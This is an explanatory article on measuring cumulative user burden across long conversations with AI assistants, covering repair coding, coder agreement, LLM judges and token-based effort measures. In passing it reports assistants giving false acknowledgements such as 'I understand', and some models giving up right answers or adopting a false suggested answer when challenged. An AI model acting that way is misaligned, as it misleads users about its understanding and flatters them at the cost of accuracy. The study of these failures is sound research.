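# Measuring cumulative user burden across long conversations with AI assistants

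## What user burden is and why single-turn scores miss it

User burden is all the time, effort and strain that a conversation with an AI assistant involves for the user, including writing messages, reading and checking replies, correcting misunderstandings, and waiting. An AI assistant is a program built on a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Developers and researchers mostly score assistants one reply at a time. These scores measure the quality of each reply but give little idea of how much work the user did to get it.

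A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. A conversation is all the turns in one chat thread. User turns are only the user's messages, so a conversation of eight turns normally has four user turns.

*User Burden Scale* (Suh, Shahriaree and colleagues, 2016), which predates today's assistants, introduced a 20-item questionnaire for computing systems of any sort. It divides burden into difficulty of use, physical burden, time and social burden, mental and emotional burden, privacy, and money. Price and privacy hardly change from turn to turn within a single conversation, so difficulty, time and mental effort are the parts worth tracking.

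Friction is any event in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards a goal, whether or not it proves useful. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for friction in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 and found it in 49.7%. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user left something unsaid and the model guessed wrong. These percentages are rough because the researchers compared each label with human coding on only ten conversations, the same ten they used to refine it.

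Friction and burden overlap, but they are not the same. A clarifying question is friction, but answering it may take the user five words and save an hour. A 900-word answer to a yes-or-no question may contain nothing that a classifier would flag, but the user still has to read it. A long conversation does not necessarily mean that something went wrong. In the Claude.ai data, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones.

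Burden can lead to abandonment or distress. Abandonment is leaving a conversation with the goal unmet. Distress is emotional strain beyond passing annoyance, whether the conversation caused it or the user already felt it.

### Conversation as joint work

The idea that conversation takes effort, which the speakers share, comes from the psychology of language. Its central concept is grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purposes. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) split this process into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting next turn. If the evidence is missing or wrong, they work on the utterance until both believe it has been understood. They need more evidence when exchanging a telephone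 number, where every digit matters, than when gossiping.

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposed that people in conversation try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. The paper called this the principle of least collaborative effort. Older theories held that a good speaker uses the fewest words the listener will understand. In the experiment, eight pairs of students worked with a screen between partners, and each student had the same twelve abstract shapes. One student, the director, described the shapes so that the other could put them in the right order, and each pair did this six times. Directors averaged 41 words and 3.7 turns per shape in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn by the sixth. One director first described a shape in a long sentence about a person skating with two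 arms out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

The principle implies that the more effort a speaker puts into the first wording, the less fixing it will usually need. Speakers still often start with a poor wording because they are short of time, a full description would be too much to take in at once, or they cannot tell what the listener will understand. A vague opening message to an assistant is therefore ordinary human practice, and it works as long as the assistant does a share of the fixing.

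People may not minimise *joint* effort when they talk. Davies (2006), in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, coded the effort in recordings of pairs in which one person guided the other along a route on a map. The speakers seemed to save their own effort, sometimes in ways that harmed the dialogue and the task. Davies also objected that nobody had a concrete way to measure joint effort, so some of the evidence that people minimise it might show only that work had changed its form. For assistants, the practical answer is to measure the user's effort, because producing another thousand words does not tire the assistant. If the user's effort grows, the user is worse off even when total effort falls.

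### Formulation, reception and repair costs

Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing an utterance, and the addressee bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven: starting up, delay, imprecise timing, changing speakers, showing things, making mistakes and repairing them. Several of these depend mainly on the medium, so they differ little between two text assistants with similar chat windows but much more between a text assistant and a voice assistant. Most of the costs to a user in a text conversation fall into three groups.

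Formulation costs are the effort of composing a message: deciding what to ask for, finding the words and typing them.

Reception costs are the effort of taking in a message, including waiting for the reply, reading it, and working out whether it is right. Checking a reply can take more effort than reading it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, points out that generative systems return output that is much larger and harder to inspect than the replies of earlier conversational agents. It adds that researchers have studied the difficulty of evaluating this output far less than the difficulty of writing prompts.

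Repair costs are the effort speakers put into repair, which means signaling and fixing a problem of understanding. The part of the conversation that caused the problem is called the trouble source. Repair also involves formulating a correction and reading the new reply, so anyone adding up the total effort has to decide which category a correction belongs to, or they will count it twice.

Clark and Brennan warn that faults "tend to snowball", because a failure to understand one utterance undermines the next. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found a matching pattern in ChatGPT logs. They counted turns that responded to a misunderstanding by correcting it, rephrasing the request or starting over. The chance of such a turn was 0.12 at the start and 0.30 right after another. A hard task could produce the same pattern, so the figures do not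 prove that one failure causes the next.

### How an assistant shifts work to the user

In one of Davies's examples, a guide who wants to send someone past a burnt cottage can first ask whether the cottage is on the other person's map, or can simply give the direction. Asking takes an extra turn, but skipping the question risks a longer repair. Between two people, the one who took the risk helps to fix the misunderstanding. When an assistant guesses wrong, the work shifts to the user, who has to notice the error, describe it, and read another reply.

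In the ChatGPT and Bing Chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues labelled, users sought clarification in 6% of their turns and assistants in 2% of theirs. Repairs made up 18% of user turns, against 3% in a comparison set where a human played the assistant. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The AI assistants also produced many acknowledgements such as "I understand", which gave a false sense of understanding. The comparison set covered different tasks and the logs come from older models, so the direction of the gaps matters more than their exact size. *Everything Counts* (2025) reports an imbalance in the same direction for voice agents, where spotting and repairing trouble "overwhelmingly rested on humans' shoulders".

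Newer models fail less often, but their replies may take more effort to read. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) took 2,000 single-message ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had recent models answer the same prompts. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the share of replies flagged for delivering too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that rise is real, users of the newer model spend less effort on repair and more on reading. The evidence for it is weak, because the language models that applied the flag reached a kappa of only 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

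Training partly explains why AI assistants tend to answer immediately instead of asking clarifying questions. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on assessment methods, describes how human raters judge single replies during training. Raters reward the immediate answer because they never see the later turns where a clarifying question would help.

### The train example

An invented conversation illustrates user burden. A user writes, "Find me a train from Cologne to Paris on Friday, under 120 euros, arriving before noon." A train that meets these requirements is on sale throughout the conversation. The assistant replies, "There is a train at 145 euros that arrives at 11:15," which is over budget. The user answers, "That's too expensive. I said under 120 euros." The assistant replies, "Sorry about that. There is a train at 95 euros that arrives at 14:10," which meets the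 budget but misses the arrival time. "That gets in too late," the user writes. "I need to arrive before noon." The assistant then asks, "What is your maximum budget?", which the user has already stated twice. The user types, "120 euros, as I already said," and the assistant replies, "There is a train at 110 euros that arrives at 11:40."

The conversation has eight turns, four of them from the user. The task needed only one user turn, because the opening message contained every fact the assistant eventually used. The user wrote one request and three repair messages, and read and checked four replies.

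In each of those three messages, the user also diagnosed what the assistant had got wrong and spelled it out. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) models a conversation as a series of updates to the assistant's picture of what the user wants, any of which may be wrong. When the user rejects a proposal, the assistant cannot tell from the rejection alone which update was wrong. If the user had written only "No, not that one", the assistant could not have known whether the problem was the price, the time or the route.

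### What a reply-by-reply score records

Suppose a scorer gives each reply a 1 if it is reasonable and a 0 if it is not. The score depends on how much of the conversation the scorer reads.

| Assistant's reply | Score from the latest message alone | Score from the whole conversation so far | What the reply costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 euros, arrives 11:15 | 0 | 0 | Spot the price, restate the budget |
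| 95 euros, arrives 14:10 | 1 | 0 | Spot the time, restate the deadline |
| Asks for the budget | 1 | 0 | State the budget a third time |
| 110 euros, arrives 11:40 | 1 | 1 | Check both conditions |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 | |

The question about the budget looks like good practice when judged against the latest message alone, because that message mentions only the arrival time. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored replies in mental-health conversations this way, pairing each with only the user message just before it. The paper acknowledges that such scores cannot show how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange. The average of its turn scores still closely tracked its scores for whole conversations, so single-turn scoring does not always mislead. It does in the train example, where two of the replies are wrong only because of what the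 user said earlier.

A scorer with the full history catches all three failures, and the average drops to 0.25. But the average still doesn't measure burden. If the user goes on to book a return ticket and everything happens the same way again, the average stays at 0.25 while the user's work doubles. Some scorers are designed to behave this way. *SKG-Eval* (2026), which checks replies for relevance, logic and consistency with earlier turns, requires that session length alone not change a session's score. That rule is fair for judging the quality of replies, but it leaves out the work that accumulates for the user.

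Grading only the end result has the opposite fault. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well language models support people in crisis, grades only the final reply in its multi-turn tasks. Under that rule, the train conversation would earn the same full marks as one in which the assistant found the right train at once. Testing a model on isolated prompts is no substitute either, because *TurnWise* (2026) found that multi-turn ability is a separate dimension from single-turn ability.

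Many users don't complain when an assistant fails, so counting complaints would miss many failures. It would catch the ones in the train example only because that user objects every time. Potts and Sudhof had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and it marked 62,557 as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Most of the conversations had only one user turn, which gave the user little chance to object, but the share was still 50% among the longer ones.

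### Abandonment and distress need their own measures

If the user sees the 14:10 arrival, closes the window and goes to the railway's website, the log holds two user turns instead of four. By turn count, this conversation was half as burdensome as the original, even though the user left without a ticket. A measure of burden alone can therefore favour the assistant that drives people away sooner, so abandonment has to appear beside it as a separate figure.

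Abandonment is hard to see in a log, because satisfied users stop writing too. Potts and Sudhof use the term "the walkaway" for a conversation that ends with the user's goal unresolved and the user never saying so. But Shao and colleagues found that users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, though they could not tell from their data which users left and tried again in a new chat.

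Distress and burden can each occur without the other. The words "as I already said" suggest annoyance, which is part of the ordinary strain of the conversation. If the user is travelling to a dying parent, the distress began before the first message, and a perfect first reply would not have removed it. A single callous sentence can also upset someone who has spent almost no effort. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) treats repeated prompts and requests for clarification as visible signs of cognitive difficulty. The train user's repeated budget fits that description, but such signs of effort don't show whether the user was upset. Workload questionnaires, which ask people how demanding they found a task, add the user's own account of the effort, but measuring distress still requires separate questions.

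Reliability can also depend on the unit being labelled. The clinicians who labelled conversations for *DistressBench* reached a kappa of 0.64 when they graded the final reply against a rubric, but only about 0.03, hardly better than chance, when they labelled individual turns in the same conversations. The researchers withdrew their analysis of how support declined from turn to turn. The labels concern the quality of the assistant's support, not the user's feelings, but the low agreement is still a reason to test any distress scale on individual turns before using it to score them.

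## Marking trouble and repair in a transcript

Repair is easier to see in a transcript than most other parts of user burden, because users have to write a message to correct a misunderstanding. Coders, who read and label transcripts, can mark and count these messages. Their categories come from conversation analysis, a field that studies recordings of ordinary talk in detail.

### Repair in ordinary conversation

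The basic description of repair comes from *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), which draws on a large collection of taped conversations. The paper uses the term "repair" rather than "correction" because speakers also stop to deal with things that are not errors, as when they search for a forgotten name. Plain mistakes also often pass without comment. A coder therefore looks for the repair first and then works back to the trouble source.

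Initiating a repair means signalling that something needs fixing, and completing it means supplying the fix. Conversation analysts call the person who produced the trouble source "self" and anyone else "other". Either can take each step, which gives four combinations. A user who types "to Paris, sorry, to Brussels" initiates and completes a self-repair. If the assistant asks "Which Friday?" and the user gives a date, the assistant has initiated the repair and the user has completed it. A user who writes "that big station in Cologne, I forget the name" initiates a repair that the assistant can complete. If the user writes "Thursday the 12th" and the assistant replies that the 12th is a Friday, the assistant has done both. When the trouble source is the assistant's reply, "self" means the assistant, so coders will make fewer mistakes if they write "user" and "assistant" instead.

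Repair can also fail. In one recording a speaker asks for an opinion, the listener says "Hm?", and the speaker drops the question. Schegloff and colleagues found that most repairs between people succeed quickly.

Nearly all repair starts within three turns, counting the turn with the trouble source. Speakers can fix a problem in the middle of their own turn or just after it. Listeners can start a repair in the next turn, which analysts call second position. If the listener answers without noticing a problem, the answer may expose a misunderstanding, which the original speaker can correct in third position. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) applies this sequence to chats with language models and notes that a third-position repair can catch a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

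In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) number the four steps of a third-position repair: request, wrong response, correction and new response. They collected instructions and corrections that people wrote for an error-prone robot moving blocks on a table, then asked 22 other people to play the robot. These people's accuracy in picking the right block rose from 68% to 75% after a correction. A correction may therefore not be enough even between people, so a coder needs to record separately whether it worked.

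"Preference" in the paper's title is a technical term for how conversations run, not what speakers want. Speakers fix most problems themselves before anyone else reacts. Listeners usually wait until the turn is over, often leaving a short extra pause, and then tend to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. In one exchange, a speaker mentions a "waiter", the listener, who evidently knew the right word, repeats "waiter" as a question, and the speaker says "Waitress, sorry". Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and when they do, they often phrase the correction as a tentative question.

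This convention affects who does the work in a chat with an assistant. The user ordinarily has to fix trouble in their own request, even if the request was clear. If the trouble is in the assistant's reply, the user can write "Are you sure?" and leave the assistant to find the error.

### How often people initiate repair, and in what form

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied repairs that the listener initiated. They recorded families and friends talking informally in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 such repairs in 48.5 hours of recordings, about one every 1.4 minutes. Frequent repair is normal, so repairs in a conversation with an assistant don't necessarily mean it went badly.

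Three forms made up 92% of the cases on average:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without saying where it is.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said.
- A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an understanding for the speaker to confirm.

People used the most specific form of request they could. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% under ordinary conditions and 78% when noise had interfered with the turn. If a first attempt failed, the next was usually more specific. The repair exchange was only about as long as the turn it fixed, and the person who initiated the repair produced a larger share of it when the request was more specific.

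How an assistant phrases a clarifying question therefore affects how much work the user must do to answer it. If the assistant asks "Could you clarify?", the user has to work out what was unclear and write it again, whereas "Do you mean 120 euros each way?" can be answered with a yes or a no.

### A coding procedure

For each repair in a transcript, a coder can record:

- the trouble source, and the turn where the trouble became visible if that is a different one
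- who initiated the repair, the user or the assistant
- its form
- who completed it
- whether it worked
- how many turns it took, from the initiation to the reply that shows the outcome

Coders need a rule for locating the trouble source, because a complaint such as "That's wrong" could refer to a misread request or a bad answer. If the assistant misread the request, the request is the trouble source and the user's correction is in third position. If the assistant understood the request but answered it incorrectly, the answer is the trouble source and the user's challenge is in second position. If the coder can't tell from the transcript which happened, they should note both turns and leave the position blank.

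The three forms from the cross-language study cover questions. Users of assistants also do other things, and Shaikh and colleagues supply labels for them in their taxonomy of grounding acts, the moves by which each side shows whether understanding is on track. Acts that advance the conversation are the expected next turn, the acknowledgement ("I see") and the follow-up ("Can you make it longer?"). Acts that disambiguate are clarification and overresponse, which means giving more than the other side reasonably asked for. The acts that address a failure matter most for burden:

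- In a repair, the user directly corrects a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python."
- In a reformulation, the user repeats or rewords the request because the reply missed it.
- In a restart, the user begins a new session with a repaired or reworded version of an instruction from the previous 30 minutes.

Since all three count as repair in the wider sense, it helps to code a direct correction as "correction". The full list of forms is open request, restricted request, restricted offer, correction, reformulation and restart. Recording the form also lets an analyst check later which strategies succeed.

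Coding one conversation at a time misses restarts. Finding them requires user identifiers and timestamps, and only one of the three datasets that Shaikh and colleagues used had the identifiers. In that dataset, 10.7% of sessions among users with several sessions were restarts. The paper describes this rate as higher than the rate of repair, which seems inconsistent with its figures of 18% of user turns for repair and 5% for reformulation. Those two figures may be swapped. Either way, they sum to 23%, compared with 7% for people talking to a human assistant.

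### Coding the train example

The table applies the scheme to the train conversation. Each miss counts as a misreading of the opening request, and the letters A, B and C mark three separate repairs.

| Turn | Message, shortened | Grounding act | What the coder records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, user | Friday train to Paris, under 120 euros, before noon | Instruction | Trouble source for A, B and C |
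| 2, assistant | 145 euros, arrives 11:15 | Next turn | Trouble A, the budget, becomes visible |
| 3, user | "That's too expensive. I said under 120 euros." | Correction | User initiates and completes A |
| 4, assistant | 95 euros, arrives 14:10 | Next turn | A works; trouble B, the arrival time, becomes visible |
| 5, user | "That gets in too late. I need to arrive before noon." | Correction | User initiates and completes B |
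| 6, assistant | "What is your maximum budget?" | Clarification | B stays open; assistant initiates C with a restricted request |
| 7, user | "120 euros, as I already said" | Reformulation | User completes C |
| 8, assistant | 110 euros, arrives 11:40 | Next turn | B and C work |

The user initiated two of the three repairs and completed all three. Repair A took two turns, B took four and C took three. These add up to nine turns, but C happened inside B, so repair occupied only six distinct turns. A report that gives only the sum would overstate the work.

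Two entries require judgement. Repair A worked at turn 4, but by turn 6 the assistant was asking for the budget again, so a coder might enter "worked, then lapsed". Turn 7 answers a question, so it could count as an ordinary next turn, but "reformulation" is the more useful label for measuring burden because the user had already supplied the answer twice. The codebook, the written instructions that coders follow, should include rules for cases like these before coding starts.

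### What happens when a user questions an answer

Whether a repair works depends partly on how the model reacts to a challenge. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, April 2026) tested five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Each model received 2,511 maths word problems with a solution and 2,600 without one. In one of the unsolvable problems, a girl arranges her crayons in rows of minus six.

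The right response to an unsolvable problem was to say in words that it had no answer, which amounts to initiating repair. The models did this in only 18% (DeepSeek) to 45% (Phi-4) of cases, although they solved 85% to 98% of the solvable problems. Between 42.2% (Phi-4) and 69.7% (Claude) of the wrong answers to unsolvable problems did mention that something was off. The percentages for these mentions are rough because the classifier that counted them was only 75% accurate.

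The researchers then questioned every answer in three ways, each in a separate copy of the conversation. They asked "Are you sure?", "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?" and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the answer to any of the problems. The ranges below cover all three questions.

| Model | Kept a right answer (solvable) | Corrected a wrong answer (solvable) | Corrected a wrong answer (unsolvable) |
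|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% | 13–45.9% |
| DeepSeek | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% | 45.3–52.4% |
| Mistral | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% | about 20–30% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their answers, including 72% to 92% of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its errors on solvable problems but also gave up about a third or more of its right answers. Mistral kept 92.2% of its right answers when the question quoted the answer back, and under 64% otherwise. Claude kept its right answers on solvable problems, but it got only about 50 of those problems wrong, so its correction rate there is based on few cases.

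The false suggestion caused errors mostly on unsolvable problems. Claude gave "36" as its answer to 1,127 of them, while GPT-4o gave that answer hardly more often than without the suggestion. Phi-4 changed less than 4% of its correct responses to unsolvable problems to wrong ones after the neutral questions, but 22.6% after the suggestion.

Some figures in the paper conflict. An appendix puts DeepSeek's accuracy on solvable problems after the follow-ups at 37%, which is too low for a model that starts at 95% and keeps more than half of its right answers. The appendix figure for Mistral is too low for the same reason. Both sets of figures still show these two models dropping many right answers.

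The same three words can affect users very differently depending on the model. With GPT-4o or Phi-4, a user who has found a real error will probably have to do more than ask. With DeepSeek or Mistral, a user who only wanted reassurance may lose a right answer and have to check the new one. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that a repair worked, and coders need to know the right answer. They also need to apply the rule on trouble sources. Lachenmaier and colleagues call their follow-ups third-position repair, counting from the original problem, but a question about the model's answer is in second position.

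The study covers maths problems and scripted questions, and developers have since released successors to several of the models, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for today's assistants. Repeating the test on a newer model requires only a set of problems with known answers and three follow-up questions.

### Agreement between coders

If two people apply the scheme to the same transcript and produce different records, a count based on either record means little. Raw agreement flatters the coders, because most turns contain no repair and two careless people will agree on those anyway. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

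kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 user turns and each marks 20 as repair. They both mark 14 of the same turns and both leave 74 unmarked, so they agree on 88% overall. If each had marked 20% of turns at random, they would be expected to agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.88 − 0.68 = 0.20) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.68 = 0.32), or about 0.63.

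Suppose repair is rarer, so that each coder marks only five turns and they agree on two of them. Observed agreement rises to 94%, but kappa drops to 0.37. Dingemanse and colleagues had this problem with lopsided categories. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works with any number of coders, and kept a variable if alpha reached 0.66 or raw agreement reached 75%. The 75% rule is lenient for rare events, since the coders in this example would pass it easily. Reporting the overlap next to kappa helps. Of the turns that at least one coder marked, both marked 14 out of 26 when repair was common and 2 out of 8 when it was rare.

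Coders should first work independently, and the report should give their agreement from that round. Shaikh and colleagues reached an average kappa of 0.71 on 108 messages, but only after the three coders had discussed their disagreements and labelled the messages again. Much of the early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. The final kappa shows that people can learn to apply the labels consistently, but it probably overstates how well two new coders would agree using the codebook.

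Each field in the record needs its own agreement figure, because two coders may agree that a repair took place but disagree about where the trouble started or whether the repair worked.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

An LLM judge can label thousands of conversations, more than people have time to read. To check the judge, at least two people label a random sample and resolve their disagreements, and the judge then labels the same sample without access to their labels. The sample must be separate from the conversations used to write the judge's instructions, or the judge will look more accurate than it is.

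The judge's marks should be checked for both recall, the share of real repairs it finds, and precision, the share of its marked repairs that are real. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 user turns contain repair, and a judge finds 80 of them but wrongly marks 5% of the other 900. It will report 125 repairs, of which 45 are false. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 64%, and its total is 25% too high.

Shaikh and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own settled labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. F1 averaged 0.75 over seven grounding acts, with 0.74 for corrections and 0.78 for reformulations. The sample contained only ten corrections and eleven reformulations, so a few different labels would have changed those two scores substantially.

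Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, had language models label repairs that the listener initiated, in natural conversations and in Dutch task dialogues. The models' labels matched the human ones only weakly, and the models were particularly poor at recognising the listener's signal of trouble. The conversations were between people, so a model may do better or worse at labelling chats with an assistant.

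Finding the trouble source is harder than spotting a correction. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* tested this in a guessing game, where a language model had to work out which earlier step had wrongly ruled out the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, against 12.5 for the paper's own method. The model may have done worse partly because it shared some of the errors that had caused the failure. An evaluator can reduce that risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the assistant. It is also safer to have the judge mark corrections and people trace them to their source.

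### Do the categories fit typed exchanges with a machine?

Conversation analysts developed these categories from talk between people, and some of the features they describe, such as cut-off words and telling pauses, don't appear in a chat log. Most self-repair is missing too, because users edit a message before they send it. That editing is part of the effort of formulating a message, but a transcript doesn't record it.

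*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which participants talked with a conversational agent through either a text interface or a person who spoke the agent's words. Participants initiated repair less often through text, and even less often when they knew the words came from an agent. A low repair count may therefore mean that users expected little from asking. Repair coding will also miss any failure the user never signals.

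Machines may not respond to repair as people do. In *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023) answered "huh?" when Siri and Google Assistant asked for a missing detail. In English, Google Assistant mostly took the word literally. The test used only about ten requests per assistant and language, and the systems predate current assistants. Still, it illustrates how a signal that people would recognise can fail as a repair.

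The forms of repair do carry over to typing, even if the rates don't. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, trained two coders to identify open requests, restricted requests and restricted offers in discussion threads. The coders agreed well, with an alpha of 0.80. They found 189 restricted offers, 158 restricted requests and only 8 open requests, which is consistent with people's habit of initiating repair as specifically as possible. In the full set of threads, which a trained classifier labelled, 44.8% of initiations received no reply. An assistant almost always replies, so failed repair in a chat is more likely to appear as an answer that misses the point.

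The Reddit study looked at conversations between people. For conversations with assistants, the best evidence is that Shaikh and colleagues applied their labels to real chat logs with fair consistency. They state that their labels describe the interaction and do not imply that a language model understands anything. A coder can mark "I said under 120 euros" as a correction without judging what happened inside the model.

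It therefore makes sense to keep the categories but not to use the human rates as a standard. One repair every 1.4 minutes can't serve as a benchmark for a chat because the user may take long breaks between turns. Repairs per user turn or per completed task are a fairer basis for comparison, and one assistant's count is most informative when compared with another's on the same tasks.

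## Counting the user's effort from the log

Coding repairs shows how often a user had to fix something, but not how much work that took. The log records some of this work, because the chat system stores each message with its sender and time. A program can count turns, words and minutes in millions of conversations without anyone reading them. Each count is only a proxy for effort, though, and can change while the effort stays the same.

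Logs usually record length in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and 100 tokens equal about 75 English words.

The table compares the train conversation with a version in which the first reply offers the right train. The user's opening message has an assumed length of 30 tokens, and each later message from the user has 15. Replies that propose a train take 250 tokens because they also list departure times, changes and booking conditions, and the budget question takes 20. The times are invented too.

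| Measure | Cost it stands for | Train conversation | Right train in first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | Overhead of each exchange | 4 | 1 |
| Correction turns | Repair | 3 | 0 |
| Tokens from the user | Formulation | 75 | 30 |
| Tokens from the assistant | Reception | 770 | 250 |
| Time from first message to last reply | Everything, including waiting | 4 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Facts the user had to repeat | Repair after lost context | 3 | 0 |

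### Turns, corrections and time

User turns are the easiest thing to count, but a turn can be anything from "ok" to a page of instructions. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) gave four people one complex task each to complete with a commercial assistant. One person, planning a 30-day trip, sent a single 138-word message and spent 71 minutes on the task. Another, specifying a mobile app, sent 12 messages totaling 1,353 words and finished in 57 minutes. Because the tasks were different, the figures don't show who worked harder, but they do show that a conversation with fewer turns and words can take the user longer.

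On a second day, the same people repeated their tasks with PAWNI, a system that interviews the user and then writes a prompt for the assistant. Everyone needed one turn with the assistant, compared with an average of 6.25 without PAWNI. That count leaves out the interview, in which PAWNI asked each person 30 to 46 questions over three to five rounds. The average time was 46.5 minutes with PAWNI and 44.0 without it, although all four people rated the work as less demanding with PAWNI on a questionnaire. PAWNI also had an advantage because everyone had already done the task once. Tests of systems with several parts should count the user's turns with all of them.

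Counting correction turns comes closer to measuring the effort users spend on repair. Sankar and colleagues define these turns as user messages that refer to an error or redirect the model. The app designer sent five and the trip planner none. The count leaves out faulty answers that users fix by hand or accept, and it includes redirections that have nothing to do with a fault, such as when the user decides to travel on Saturday instead. Coders therefore need to separate changes of mind from corrections.

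Elapsed time includes waiting, reading, checking and writing, as well as any time the user spends on the phone or at lunch. Timestamps can separate waiting, which lasts from the user's message to the end of the reply, from everything else, which happens between the reply and the user's next message. Analysts should set a cut-off for long gaps, such as ten minutes, and report the results both with and without gaps that exceed it.

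The last reply is a separate problem because no message follows it, so the log doesn't show how long the user spent reading and checking it. The successful conversation in the table therefore lasts only ten seconds, all spent waiting. Leaving out the reading time favours an assistant that ends with a very long answer. Sankar and colleagues avoided the problem by timing each session until the participant declared the task complete, which is possible in a study but not with an ordinary log.

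When users repeat a fact, they redo work they have already done. The train user repeats the budget twice and the arrival time once. A search for identical wording would miss a user who first types "120 euros" and later "a hundred and twenty", so this count needs a human coder or an LLM judge. Some repetition is deliberate, as when a careful user restates the date before paying.

### Weighted token cost

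Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, combine writing and reading in one figure:

C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

User tokens stand for the effort of composing messages, and agent (assistant) tokens stand for the effort of reading replies. Agent tokens get the lower weight because people usually read faster than they compose. Repair has no separate term because every correction already adds both user and agent tokens.

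The user's effort is 75 + 0.5 × 770 = 460 in the train conversation and 30 + 0.5 × 250 = 155 in the successful version. The assistant's three failures account for the difference of 305, which is about twice the effort of the task itself. Each wrong train adds 140, with 125 for reading the reply and 15 for correcting it. The needless question about the budget adds only 25, making it the mildest failure by this measure, though many users would find it the most annoying.

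The weight of 0.5 is a convention. If a user reads 240 words a minute and writes 40, a weight based on time would be one sixth. Checking a reply takes extra effort, which is a reason to set the weight higher. With a weight of one sixth, the two conversations would score about 203 and 72, so the failed one would still score nearly three times as high. The choice of weight makes little difference here because the user both writes and reads more in the failed conversation.

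The weight given to reading makes a large difference when an assistant writes more so that the user can write less. Suppose a user writes 100 tokens and reads 200 with assistant A, but writes 40 and reads 600 with assistant B. If each token read counts as half a token written, the user's burden is 200 with A and 340 with B. At any weight below 0.15, B has the lower burden. A report should therefore give the two token counts separately, alongside any combined figure. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in a test of research agents that can stop to ask for guidance. They report the tokens in the agent's questions separately from those in the answers, and caution that fewer tokens are not necessarily better.

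Imai and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the weight. They scored each session by the quality of its result minus the user's effort, then ranked the sessions again using weights up to 2 and other counts of effort, such as turns or user tokens alone. All the rankings correlated at 0.70 or more, but they share the same quality scores, so they would agree to some extent even if the effort counts did not. The researchers tried no weight between 0 and 0.5, where a weight based on reading speed would probably fall. In the larger of their two datasets, the ranking correlated at 0.96 with one that counted only agent tokens, so the user's own writing had little influence on it.

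The paper acknowledges that the formula leaves out a good deal, including any direct measure of attention, frustration or the effort of checking whether an answer is correct. It assigns the same effort to a 300-token legal clause as to a 300-token joke.

### Counting only what the user wrote and read

Token counts from billing records can greatly overstate the user's burden. Chat software generally resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message, and the records count all of it as input. In the train conversation, the four inputs would be 30, 295, 560 and 595 tokens, for a total of 1,480, although the user wrote only 75.

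Raw token totals count repeated text in the accumulated history, so they make long conversations look far more burdensome than they were. The error grows with the length of the conversation. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) removed the repeated text from the accumulated histories of 5,000 real chats, which cut the tokens by 22% in chats of two to four turns and by more than 91% in chats of 20 to 49 turns.

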